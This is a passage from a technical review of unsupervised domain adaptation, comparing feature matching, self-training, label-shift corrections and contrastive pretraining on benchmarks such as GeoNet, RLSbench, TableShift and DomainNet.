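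Other recent papers use WILDS in ways that reveal little about those collections. *Unified modality separation* (2025) presents an adaptation method, but its WILDS test removes the pseudo-labeling and treats the target as unseen. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) uses unlabeled slides from the target hospital to choose when to stop training. It fine-tunes DINOv2, a large network pretrained on images without labels, and reports that the hospital shift persists even with DINOv2's features. The error on source validation data kept falling until the eighth pass through the data, by which point the model had already overfitted to the source hospitals. A second model's pseudo-labels for the target slides offer another way to compare candidate stopping points.

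Both this paper and *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) use the tumor slides, which are small and quick to train on. The second paper used a copy from another site because the benchmark's download server was unreachable. In their *get started* guide, the WILDS maintainers advise against developing methods on the slides alone because results on them vary so much between random seeds.

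## Do the gains survive a change of country or class mix?

The gains mostly do not survive either change. Adaptation methods tend to do no better than standard training when the target is another country, and many do worse when class proportions change sharply. Correcting for the new proportions restores some of the gain, but the correction assumes that examples of each class still look roughly the same.

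### Photographs from the United States and Asia

Kalluri and colleagues built the GeoNet dataset from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, sorted by location into the United States and Asia. One part covers 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and railway stations, with about 180,000 training photos from each region. The other covers 600 kinds of object, with about 155,000 American and 69,000 Asian training photos. They ran eight adaptation methods in both directions, starting each from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table includes four of them. MemSAC, which compares new examples with a stored memory of earlier ones, did best in three of the four transfers.

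| Target accuracy (%) | Scenes, USA to Asia | Scenes, Asia to USA | Objects, USA to Asia | Objects, Asia to USA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 36.3 | 21.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 |
| DANN | 29.6 | 16.6 | 32.9 | 38.4 |
| CDAN | 30.5 | 17.0 | 35.9 | 39.9 |
| MCC | 30.1 | 17.2 | 35.7 | 39.9 |
| MemSAC | 34.7 | 15.8 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Fully labeled ceiling | 49.6 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 56.4 |

All 32 results (eight methods on four transfers) are below the source-only score. For scenes from the USA to Asia, DANN's relative gain is

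$$\frac{29.58 - 36.27}{49.63 - 36.27} = \frac{-6.69}{13.36} = -50\%$$

MemSAC's relative gain on these scenes is −12 percent. On objects it nearly ties with the source-only model, although the ceiling is 23 points higher. MCC's relative gain is −46 percent on the same scenes, compared with about +32 percent on Office-Home in the tests by Lalou and colleagues.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the experimental setup. Kalluri and colleagues used each method's published settings, which other researchers had chosen for other datasets. With a small enough weight on the adaptation loss, DANN behaves almost like standard training, so careful tuning should at least reduce the drop. The Asian scene photos also came from two sources, so the methods adapted to photos that differ somewhat from the test photos. The test photos have labels that people checked by hand, while most of the training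 photos came from a search of Flickr tags in English and six other languages. But the training and test object photos came from the same web collection, and adaptation did not help there either.

### What changes between countries

Kalluri and colleagues divide each image into a foreground $f$, the object itself, and a background $b$, and write

$$p(x, y) = p(b \mid y)\; p(f \mid y)\; p(y)$$

A change in the first factor is *context shift*. For example, American and Asian living rooms can have different walls and floors. A change in the second is *design shift*, such as differences in the shapes of candles, castles and mailboxes. A change in the third, the class proportions, is *prior shift*. Railway stations and monasteries are more common in the Asian photos, and baseball stadiums are more common in the American ones. The formula assumes that object and background are independent once the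 class is known. This is a rough simplification because furniture usually matches the room.

The errors of a model trained on American photos fit this account. Its accuracy fell least on food, such as bottled water and ice cream, where neither the object nor its surroundings change much. Accuracy fell considerably on animals, which look the same everywhere but appear in different habitats. In one photo, the model based its prediction on the right object, an oil lamp, but classified it as a bouquet.

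Kalluri and colleagues tested the effect of class proportions by making a balanced version of the data with 200 to 300 photos per class, which meant dropping about a quarter of the classes. For scenes, the gap between accuracy on American and Asian photos fell from 20.1 to 12.9 points, so unequal proportions may explain a little over a third of it. Having fewer classes to confuse could also account for some of the improvement. For objects, the gap fell from 19.4 to 15.4 points, but mainly because accuracy on American photos dropped from 56.4 to 52.7 percent while accuracy on Asian photos hardly changed.

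Most of the gap therefore comes from differences in context and design, and design is especially hard to learn from unlabeled photos. If a mailbox in Asia looks unlike the mailboxes in the American training set, the model can learn from thousands of unlabeled photos that the object is common, but not that it is a mailbox. Matching features can even lower accuracy by pushing those photos toward whichever American class they resemble.

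Countries also differ in which classes exist. The main GeoNet tests leave out any object class with fewer than 20 photos in either region. Kalluri and colleagues made a separate test from the 200 most photographed classes in each region, and only 62 classes appear in both sets. The best method designed for mismatched classes recognized 38.5 percent of the photos from shared classes, while a model trained on target labels recognized 70.7 percent. Without a source-only score, it is hard to tell whether adaptation helped.

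Recent work on satellite images often focuses on appearance. *FlowEO* (2025) describes methods that use a generative model to make target images look like source images, without changing the classifier. This could correct for a different sensor or season, but not for an unfamiliar kind of building.

Unlabeled images may be more useful for choosing which labeled data to train on. *OT on the Map* (2026) measures how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained on another region instead of the target region, and tries to predict that loss without labels. Distances between the regions' features predicted the loss better than geographic distances did. A mapping agency with labels from twenty countries could use feature distances to choose the few best suited to training a model for a new country.

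### Changing only the class proportions

In GeoNet, class proportions change together with everything else. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, varied the proportions separately. They took 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including Office-Home, DomainNet, VisDA and three WILDS tasks, and formed 56 pairs of source and target. They left each source unchanged, because developers can usually choose their training data but not what arrives later. For each target they drew new class proportions at random from

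$$p_T(y) \sim \text{Dirichlet}\big(\alpha\, p_0(y)\big)$$

where $p_0(y)$ are the original proportions and a smaller $\alpha$ gives more extreme draws. For two equally common classes, $\alpha = 10$ changes a class's share by a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the most severe setting, one of the two classes ends up with less than a tenth of the data in about six draws out of ten. With five levels of severity and two draws at each, this gave 560 tests. Garg and colleagues trained more than 30,000 models and used no target labels to choose settings or decide when to stop.

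When the class proportions stayed the same or changed only a little, adaptation often beat the source-only model. When they changed severely, every popular method for images except Noisy Student tended to do worse than the source-only model. The theory discussed earlier predicts this for methods that match features, but Garg and colleagues also found it for self-training and test-time methods.

SENTRY, a self-training method designed for changes in class proportions, also did worse when those proportions changed. It uses a prediction only if the model gives the same answer on most of several altered copies of the image. In adapting from product pictures to clip art, its score fell from 45.8 percent with the original proportions to 27.3 percent with the most severe change. FixMatch fell from 41.5 to 39.4 percent on the same test images. Each level of change uses a different selection of images,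 so part of these drops may reflect how hard the newly common classes are.

### How far resampling and reweighting help

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any adaptation method.

*Resampling* balances the classes in the data that the method trains on. The source sample contains every class equally often. Before each pass through the data, the current model labels the target images, and training draws equally from each predicted class. If 90 percent of the target hospital's slides show tumors and the model labels every slide correctly, the method trains on half tumors and half normal tissue from each hospital, so matching features between the hospitals no longer forces errors.

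Imperfect predictions weaken the correction considerably. Suppose the model finds 80 percent of the tumors and raises no false alarms. Of every 100 target slides, it labels 72 as tumor and 28 as normal, but 18 of those 28 are actually tumors. Drawing equally from the two predicted groups gives a sample with 82 percent tumors, only slightly more balanced than the original 90 percent.

*Reweighting* changes the finished model's predictions. It estimates the target proportions $\hat q$ from the classifier's confusion matrix, as in the earlier example from the section on feature matching, and adjusts the probability $f_j$ of each class:

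$$f'_j = \frac{\hat q_j f_j}{\sum_k \hat q_k f_k}$$

If a model trained on balanced classes gives a slide a 40 percent chance of showing a tumor, but 90 percent of the hospital's slides show one, the corrected probability is (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 86 percent. The correction requires no retraining and also works for a source-only model.

The table shows averages over all five severity levels. "Self-training" means FixMatch for images and plain pseudo-labeling for text and tabular data. "Corrected" means reweighting alone for the source-only model and both corrections for the others.

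| Target accuracy (%) | Source-only | Source-only, corrected | DANN | DANN, corrected | Self-training | Self-training, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor slides | 77.0 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| Land use | 69.0 | 70.3 | 60.1 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 66.7 |
| DomainNet | 50.5 | 48.2 | 51.9 | 53.5 | 58.0 | 57.8 |
| VisDA | 53.4 | 52.1 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 73.8 |
| All 11 image datasets | 68.9 | 69.0 | 70.9 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
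| Online comments | 86.8 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 88.8 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| Income | 77.4 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| Hospital readmission | 57.6 | 59.0 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 57.9 |

The corrections add less than a point on average for images, but the gain depends on how much the class proportions change. Garg and colleagues report that the corrections often add 2 to 10 points when the proportions change a lot and make a difference of less than half a point when they stay the same. That makes the corrections a low-risk choice for a developer who doesn't know how the class mix will change.

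On the text and tabular tasks, most of the benefit comes from reweighting the source-only model, which uses the unlabeled data only to estimate how common each class is and does not adapt the network. For online comments, reweighting alone adds 2.3 points, and the adapted models in the table score slightly below the reweighted model. For income, reweighting accounts for 2.6 of the 3.4 points that corrected self-training gains.

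Reweighting alone lowers the source-only score on DomainNet and VisDA. It relies on an estimate of the target class proportions, which assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same in both domains, but a classifier trained on renderings makes many more errors on photographs. An adapted classifier makes fewer, which is probably why it estimates the proportions better. Adaptation and correction therefore work better together on such data. On VisDA, DANN gains 16.3 points over the source-only model without the corrections and 19.8 with them.

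Adaptation failed most clearly on land use, where all nine methods in the image tests scored below the source-only model. Resampling made DANN worse. The task has 62 classes, several of them hard to tell apart, so a sample balanced across predicted classes may contain many mislabeled images in the rare ones. The source-only model with reweighting had the best land-use result in any version.

On the tumor slides, DANN gains 9.7 points in the study by Garg and colleagues but lost 13.6 in the study by Sagawa and colleagues. In the Sagawa study, the unlabeled patches had a very different class mix from the test patches. Garg and colleagues split the target data at random, so their two sets have the same mix. This supports the suspicion that the unlabeled class mix contributed to DANN's earlier failure. But a random split also lets patches from the same slide appear in both sets, which makes adaptation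 easier, and Garg and colleagues average their scores over the source hospitals and two new ones.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues' reweighted version of DANN had restored much of the lost accuracy in their own experiments, but in this comparison it averaged 70.8 percent on images, no better than plain DANN's 70.9. Garg and colleagues suggest that weighting examples in the loss has little effect on a large network after many passes through the data, but that changing how often examples appear does have an effect.

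The contents of a class can also change while the class proportions stay the same. Four of the image datasets group ImageNet classes into broader categories and put different subclasses in the source and target, as if a model learned "dog" from some breeds and had to recognize others. On average across the four, FixMatch scored 0.7 points higher than standard training and DANN scored 0.8 points lower. These networks had no pretraining. A model pretrained on ImageNet might do better, but it would already have seen the target subclasses.

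### Tables, where the labels themselves may change

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collected 15 prediction tasks from medicine, finance, education and public policy. Well-tuned decision-tree models lost between 1 and 34 points of accuracy when the setting changed, and the loss was larger where class proportions changed more (correlation 0.71). Methods designed to withstand such changes often made accuracy worse, but they had no target data, so they could only be trained for many possible class mixes at once.

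*AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the class proportions from the incoming rows. It tones down overconfident predictions, multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its estimated target share to its source share, and averages the result with the original prediction. On home-equity loans, one of Gardner and colleagues' tasks, this raised a neural network's macro F1 from 38.2 to 64.5. Six other test-time methods gained at most 0.4 points on any of the six tasks, and some lost far more. Many self-training methods require a network's features to form a separate cluster for each class, and Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results to the lack of such clusters in networks trained on tables.

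The correction changes only the model's outputs, so it also works for decision trees. With CatBoost, a tree method, macro F1 rose on all six tasks, by 0.7 to 13.8 points. On the loan task, macro F1 rose from 51.7 to 65.4, but balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) barely changed, from 65.4 to 65.5. The correction seems to have reduced errors on one class and increased them on the other, which suited the new class mix but didn't make the model better at telling good loans from bad.

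Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reach a less hopeful diagnosis in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They looked at 169 moves between places or periods in which a model lost more than 8 points. In 87 percent of them, a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the relation between inputs and labels, caused more than half of the loss. For example, an income model trained in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and the changed relation accounted for 89 percent of that. Tables are prone to this because they leave out relevant variables. When Liu and colleagues added a column on how well people speak English, the loss fell to 2.1 points.

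Label shift and a changed relation between inputs and label can describe the same event. Suppose people with a certain job, education and working week have a 70 percent chance of a high income in California and a 40 percent chance in Puerto Rico. The relation between inputs and label has changed, but high incomes have also become rarer, so anyone who measures class proportions will find label shift. The remedy depends on which description is closer. If both places have the same mix of jobs, education and working hours, the model's predictions will be the same in both, so the estimated class proportions won't change and reweighting will do nothing.

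A few target labels are more useful in such cases. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) used a language model to turn each row of a table into features, and tested 7,650 shifts from one place to another. The features alone did not consistently help, but models built on them adapted well with as few as 32 labeled rows from the target.

### Change over time

Old models can fail even when the place stays the same. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* gives the example of a widely used sepsis warning system that the software company Epic developed on data from 2013 to 2015. In 2018 and 2019, the system performed worse than expected at one American health system and raised many false alarms.

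Unlabeled data ought to help with changes over time. Among the natural shifts that Liu and colleagues studied, changes in the inputs were the main problem only when the shift was over time. A model of public health insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and only 13 percent of that loss came from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the income and readmission tasks in Garg and colleagues' study, models were also trained on one year and used in later ones. The gains there were modest, and they were measured with artificial changes in class proportions added to the natural changes.

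Matching features across past years is a poor substitute for having data from the future. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) treated successive periods of the training data as separate domains and applied CORAL to them. On land use, accuracy on later images was 49.4 percent, compared with 54.1 percent for standard training. None of the 12 alternatives tested consistently beat standard training. Training on the years in order, so that the most recent labels had the most influence, raised accuracy from 45.9 to 50.3 percent for sorting research papers by title, where the change is gradual. But it lowered accuracy on land use to 44.3 percent.

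## Does self-supervised pretraining on both domains do better?

Self-supervised pretraining on both domains usually does better than standard training when the network has no other pretraining, and on several benchmarks it does as well as the best feature-matching and self-training methods. On WILDS, Sagawa and colleagues tested a contrastive method, SwAV, which had the best result on tumor slides but lowered the score on camera traps. One theory is that the outcome depends on how random image alterations link the two domains, but measurements on real images only partly support it.

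### Pretraining on pooled images

Developers first put the unlabeled source and target images into one pool and train an encoder on it. Contrastive pretraining makes two randomly altered copies of an image, $x$ and $x^+$, and teaches the encoder $\phi$ to give them similar features, while giving different images, $x$ and $x'$, different features:

$$L_{\text{pretrain}} = \mathbb{E}\big[d_+(\phi(x), \phi(x^+))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[d_-(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\big]$$

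Here $d_+$ and $d_-$ measure distance. Without the second term, the encoder could map every image to the same point. After pretraining, developers add a classifier to the encoder and fine-tune on the source labels, as in standard training. Neither step uses domain labels, so the training doesn't explicitly push the features of two hospitals together.

Comparing every image with every other is expensive. SwAV, which Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, compares images with a set of learned reference points, called prototypes, instead. A training step works as follows:

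1. Cut two large crops and several small ones from each image, and randomly flip, recolor and blur them.
2. Compute a feature vector $z$ of length 1 for each crop.
3. Match the large crops to the most similar prototypes, with the condition that every prototype receives an equal share of the batch. Each large crop's *code* $q$ lists how strongly it belongs to each prototype.
4. Predict the code of one crop from the features of another.

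For two crops $s$ and $t$ of the same image, the loss is $\ell(z_t, q_s) + \ell(z_s, q_t)$, where

$$\ell(z_t, q_s) = -\sum_k q_s^{(k)} \log p_t^{(k)}, \qquad p_t^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(z_t \cdot c_k / \tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_t \cdot c_{j} / \tau)}$$

The $c_k$ are the prototypes, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the prediction favors the nearest one. Giving each prototype an equal share of the images stops the network from giving every image the same code. There are usually many more prototypes than classes, so a common class can occupy several of them, and the classes need not be equally common.

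Caron and colleagues tested SwAV and other self-supervised methods without a shift between domains. On ImageNet, a linear classifier on fixed SwAV features reached 75.3 percent accuracy, compared with 76.5 percent for a network trained with labels throughout. Adding small crops raised the accuracy of several of the self-supervised methods by 2 to 4 points.

### Results against feature matching and self-training

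Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested the recipe on four benchmarks in *Connect, Not Collapse*. Their version of DomainNet has 40 classes in four styles. Living-17 and Entity-30 are ImageNet subclass datasets from the previous section, in which "ape" might mean gibbons in the source and gorillas in the target. The fourth benchmark pairs STL-10 with CIFAR-10, which share nine classes. No method started from a network pretrained on ImageNet's labels.

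| Target accuracy (%) | DomainNet, 12 transfers | Living-17 | Entity-30 | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.7 | 63.3 | 52.5 | 57.4 |
| DANN | 45.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| SENTRY | 31.6 | 75.5 | 58.9 | 53.8 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 44.9 | 75.1 | 62.0 | 75.4 |
| Contrastive pretraining, extra domains | 51.7 | 82.0 | 65.9 | – |

Standard training and DANN used the same strong augmentation as the contrastive method. SENTRY, the self-training method from the previous section, did better without it on some benchmarks, so the table shows the higher of its two scores. Without strong augmentation, standard training scored 26.7 percent on DomainNet and DANN scored 38.4 percent.

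The last column shows results for SimCLR, a contrastive method that compares the images in a batch directly, with a network pretrained only on CIFAR images. This network scored 75.4 percent, far above DANN but about the same as the 75.3 percent Shu and colleagues had reported for their clustering-based method.

The gains depend on the target images. When Shen and colleagues pretrained only on source images, accuracy was 62.7 percent on Living-17 and 52.3 percent on Entity-30, no better than standard training. Pretraining only on target images gave 70.4 and 60.3 percent. The table shows the scores for pretraining on both.

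The tuning favored SwAV's competitors. Shen and colleagues used target test labels to choose settings for DANN, SENTRY and standard training, but they chose SwAV's settings once, on Living-17, without any labels. However, they scored every method at the end of training, which hurt SENTRY. Stopping SENTRY when its source accuracy peaked raised its score to 79.2 percent on Living-17 and 63.5 percent on Entity-30, both higher than the scores for contrastive pretraining.

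The near tie with DANN on DomainNet also averages over large differences. Contrastive pretraining beat DANN by 7 to 19 points on the three transfers to photographs but lost by 5 to 14 points on all six transfers to sketches or clip art. A developer choosing between them would need to know which kind of target they had.

The "extra domains" row comes from pretraining once on a larger pool that includes other related domains. DANN and SENTRY did not get those images, so the comparison isn't fair. But it does show that a single pretrained encoder can serve many targets, a practical advantage over DANN, which needs a new training run for each.

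### Why features that separate the domains can still transfer

Matching features does not seem necessary for transfer. On DomainNet, SwAV had almost the same accuracy as DANN, although its features separated the domains more. A simple classifier could tell which domain an image came from with an error of about 8 percent using SwAV's features, compared with 14 percent using DANN's. The divergence estimate from the section on feature matching, $2(1-2e)$, is therefore about 1.7 for SwAV and 1.5 for DANN, out of a maximum of 2.

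Shen and colleagues explain this with four example images, a sketch and a photograph each of a clock and a butterfly. Only the sketches have labels. Altering the images can make them harder to tell apart. A small crop might show only a curved edge that could belong to either object, and a photograph without its colors looks more like a sketch. The *link strength* between two images is the chance that two randomly altered copies of one original look like those two images.

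Suppose the link strength is 0.10 between an image and itself, 0.06 between images that share only their class, 0.05 between images that share only their domain, and 0.04 between images that share neither. In the order clock sketch, butterfly sketch, clock photo, butterfly photo, the strengths form the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & 0.05 & 0.06 & 0.04 \\ 0.05 & 0.10 & 0.04 & 0.06 \\ 0.06 & 0.04 & 0.10 & 0.05 \\ 0.04 & 0.06 & 0.05 & 0.10 \end{pmatrix}$$

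For one form of contrastive loss, the best features can be calculated exactly. An encoder with $k$ features keeps the $k$ eigenvectors of $A$ with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern of pluses and minuses over the four images, and its eigenvalue measures how well that pattern agrees with the links. The first row of $A$ gives the class pattern's eigenvalue, 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.07. The last column of the table uses a second set of strengths: 0.10 for the same image, 0.04 for the same class only, 0.06 for the same domain only and 0.05 for neither.

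| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue, first case | Eigenvalue, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The encoder in the first case has room for three features and keeps the constant, class and domain patterns. The domain feature separates sketches from photos perfectly, but it has the same value for both labeled sketches, so it doesn't help a classifier trained on them tell them apart. Only the class feature differs between the two sketches, and it also classifies both photos correctly.

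In the second case, a clock photo has a stronger link to a butterfly sketch than to a clock sketch, and the encoder drops the class pattern. A classifier trained on the sketches must use the mixed pattern, which has the opposite sign on the photos, so it labels both sketches correctly and both photos incorrectly. As with feature matching, checking predictions against the source labels would not reveal the error.

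Subtracting the two relevant eigenvalues shows what decides the outcome:

$$\lambda_{\text{class}} - \lambda_{\text{mixed}} = 2\,(\text{same-class link} - \text{link with neither in common})$$

The same-class link here connects a sketch and a photo. Shen and colleagues extend the result to many images and classes, assuming that alterations most often change neither class nor domain and least often change both. Their proof also assumes that links occur at random with fixed probabilities, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

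In *Beyond Separability*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result that doesn't require strong links between different classes in the same domain. Every target image must be linked much more strongly to its own class in the source than to any other source class (eight times is enough), and each class within a domain must form a well-connected group. The links between domains can still be weak. Their proof covers a slightly different classifier, which averages the features of each source class and corrects for how the features vary together.

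Contrastive pretraining can also correctly classify target images that standard training and DANN may misclassify. In another example constructed by Shen and colleagues, altering a labeled source image never produces two of the six target images. Standard training and DANN can therefore get both wrong, a target error of one third, even when they minimize their losses perfectly. The unlabeled target images link those two to the rest in a chain, and contrastive pretraining classifies all six correctly if the same-class links are strong enough.

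### Do real images meet the conditions?

Shen and colleagues estimated link strengths on real data by training a classifier to tell apart altered images from two groups, such as clock photos and clock sketches. They used the classifier's error as the strength of the link. On DomainNet, the average error was 27.4 percent for groups that shared only their class, 32.9 percent for those that shared only their domain and 25.1 percent for those that shared neither. Both DomainNet and Living-17 met the conditions.

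They then used link strengths to predict accuracy on the 12 DomainNet transfers:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \left(\frac{\text{same-class link}}{\text{link with neither}}\right)^{14.9} \left(\frac{\text{same-domain link}}{\text{link with neither}}\right)^{2.7}$$

"Accuracy" here is relative to the worst transfer to the same target, since some targets are harder than others. The formula explained 78 percent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.78$), while the same kind of formula explained only about 21 percent for DANN and SENTRY. That suggests the links matter specifically for contrastive pretraining. But Shen and colleagues fitted the two exponents to the same 12 results, and the transfers involve only six pairs of styles. The first exponent is also so large that a 5 percent increase in the first ratio would double the prediction.

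A pruning test gives stronger evidence because it directly changes the links between the domains. Shen and colleagues took four Living-17 classes and trained a classifier to tell source images from target images. They then pretrained only on the images it classified most confidently, which removed those that could link the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 percent lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size. Pretraining only on the least confidently classified images did not cause the same drop.

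The theory is less successful at explaining the difference between tumor slides and camera traps. Qu and Xie estimated links for both in a similar way:

| Estimated link strength | Same class only | Same domain only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor slides | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
| Camera traps | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |

On camera traps, images that share only a domain are more weakly linked than images that share neither domain nor class, which breaks one of the conditions set by Shen and colleagues. Qu and Xie think this is probably why pretraining hardly helped there, but the more general theorem doesn't need that condition. The ratio that matters most in both the four-image example and the DomainNet formula is higher for camera traps (1.53) than for slides (1.05), so it wrongly predicts that pretraining helps more on camera traps. Qu and Xie's camera-trap network learned from ImageNet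 rather than from camera-trap photos, so its small gain is weak evidence about these links. Sagawa and colleagues did pretrain on camera-trap photos, and their poor result is better evidence of a failure, but the measured links do not clearly explain it.

### Adding self-training afterward

Even with contrastive features, the classifier is trained only on source labels. Shen and colleagues trained separate linear classifiers on the source and the target, and found that their directions in feature space were only partly similar. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet.

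In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) used the unlabeled target images twice. They pretrained with SwAV on both domains, fine-tuned on source labels, and then ran FixMatch on the target images. They started all networks from random weights and used source accuracy to guide their choice of settings.

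| Target accuracy (%) | Standard training | Self-training | Contrastive pretraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ImageNet subclass datasets | 57.5 | 68.1 | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| Land use | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VisDA | 20.9 | 38.0 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| Office-Home | 9.5 | 10.5 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| Average of all eight datasets | 48.9 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 |

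Combining contrastive pretraining with self-training gave the best score on every dataset. Without a shift between labeled and unlabeled images, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised the average only from 79.3 to 80.1 percent. To find out why it helps more under a shift, Garg and colleagues froze each network's features and trained a new linear classifier on them, once with source labels and once with target labels.

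Classifiers trained on target labels scored about 14 points higher with contrastive features than with features from networks without contrastive pretraining, so contrastive features contain more usable information about the target. Self-training hardly changed that score, but it made the classifier trained on *source* labels considerably better on the target. Contrastive pretraining therefore mainly improves the features, and self-training mainly helps a source-trained classifier use them. This fits the requirement, described in the section on self-training, that pseudo-labels start out mostly correct, since better features make the initial pseudo-labels more accurate.

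The lack of ImageNet pretraining is one detail of the setup that limits how far these gains apply. On Office-Home, the combination reached 27.1 percent, but in tests by Musgrave and colleagues, a source-only model that started from ImageNet weights averaged 62.6 percent. The two studies used different sets of transfers, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. For ordinary objects, labeled photographs from elsewhere evidently help much more than a few thousand unlabeled ones from the target.

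The other is the class mix. Garg and colleagues assume in their analysis that class proportions stay the same. On the same four ImageNet subclass datasets in *RLSbench*, where proportions varied and were sometimes very different, FixMatch beat standard training by only 0.7 points on average, versus more than 10 points here. A hospital with an unusual mix of patients should not expect the larger gain.

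### Alterations designed for the shift

In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) designed image alterations for particular shifts instead of relying on random crops and color changes. These included the pasted animals and varied stain colors that Qu and Xie later used. The method needs no unlabeled target data, so it is a less demanding alternative to pretraining, and the two could also be combined.

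Their main idea is that an alteration should randomize only the differences between domains that are irrelevant to the label. The number of trees in a camera's view is irrelevant, but the habitat, such as savanna or rainforest, helps predict which species will appear. Pasting animals only onto backgrounds from cameras that had photographed the same species therefore raised the camera-trap score from 30.2 to 36.5, compared with 34.7 for pasting them onto any background.

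The same approach worked on sound. Gao and colleagues trained a model to recognize birds in recordings from nine microphones and tested it on recordings from other microphones. Mixing bird calls into recordings from the same region and varying the volume raised the score from 27.8 to 37.8, while mixing across all regions raised it to 33.7. Background noise, such as the sound of insects, helps identify the region and therefore which birds are likely.

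For linear regression, they also proved why more data from the same places is a poor substitute. Let $D$ be the number of training domains, $p$ the number of features that vary between domains, and $E$ the extra error of a model that ignores all such features. With fewer domains than features, standard training has an expected extra error of at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right) E$$

even with unlimited examples from each domain. With 100 cameras and 500 features, that is 80 percent of $E$. Random flips and similar general alterations do not lower this bound. Alterations that randomize all domain differences, useful ones included, leave the error at $E$ however many cameras there are. If they randomize only the irrelevant features, the error shrinks roughly as $(\log D)/D$ once there are enough domains to learn the useful ones.

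Qu and Xie propose Connect Later, which uses general alterations for pretraining and targeted ones for fine-tuning. It helped most on their astronomy tasks, where they pretrained the network by hiding 60 percent of each object's brightness measurements and having it fill them in. On the classification task described earlier, pretraining alone added 6.6 points, about as much as targeted alterations alone. Using both added 18.6 points, more than the sum of the separate gains.

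In the second astronomy task, the network predicts an object's redshift, a number that indicates its distance. Standard training had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.320 on the target. Pretraining lowered it to 0.277, targeted alterations to 0.286, and the two together to 0.247. Self-training with the targeted alterations gave 0.289, no better than the alterations alone. Pretraining on hidden measurements therefore offers a way to use unlabeled data in regression, where pseudo-labels add little.

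### Continuing from an existing network

Developers now usually start from a public image network, rather than random weights, and continue its self-supervised training on unlabeled images from the target field. Researchers call this *post-pretraining* or continued pretraining. *ADAPT* (2026), for example, starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, and continues on unlabeled images from one public archive of skin photographs, using a single graphics processor. It cites earlier work in which combining self-supervised training on medical images with large-scale supervised pretraining improved robustness to shifts in six kinds of medical imaging.

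Continuing the training can also make a network lose useful features it learned earlier. Jha, Tuytelaars and Asano (2025), in *Unsupervised Parameter Efficient Source-free Post-pretraining*, limit this by training only a small set of added parameters, penalizing features that become too alike, and joining the new features to the original ones. The training task resembles SwAV's but uses fixed prototypes. With a linear classifier, the average accuracy of a version of CLIP on eight datasets rose from 84.9 to 87.1 percent. DINOv2's accuracy on satellite images rose from 92.0 to 97.1 percent when test images were labeled using their nearest neighbors. A smaller network's accuracy on textures fell from 71.3 to 70.3 percent.

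These scores show that unlabeled images can improve a network's features for a new field. They don't measure source-to-target transfer, because Jha and colleagues used labeled target images for the linear classifier and the nearest neighbors. A classifier trained on another hospital's labels might still perform poorly with those features, as experiments by Garg and colleagues suggest.

Other recent results depend on how much the new images differ from the original ones. *DIET-CP* (2025) continued pretraining on small datasets, which improved performance on tasks unlike the network's original data but did not help, or hurt, on some tasks that required fine distinctions within familiar data. *Enhancing Semantic Segmentation with Continual Self-Supervised Pre-training* (Ebouky, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2025) froze most of the network and trained small added modules, which consistently improved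 the labeling of individual pixels in fields with little data.

Batch size matters too, since many self-supervised methods rely on comparisons within a batch to keep features distinct. In *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), continued training of a medium-sized DINOv2 raised nearest-neighbor accuracy from 90.1 percent by about 8 points in most settings, but one standard method lowered it by 5.7 points when batches were small.

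## How much does adaptation add to a large pretrained model?

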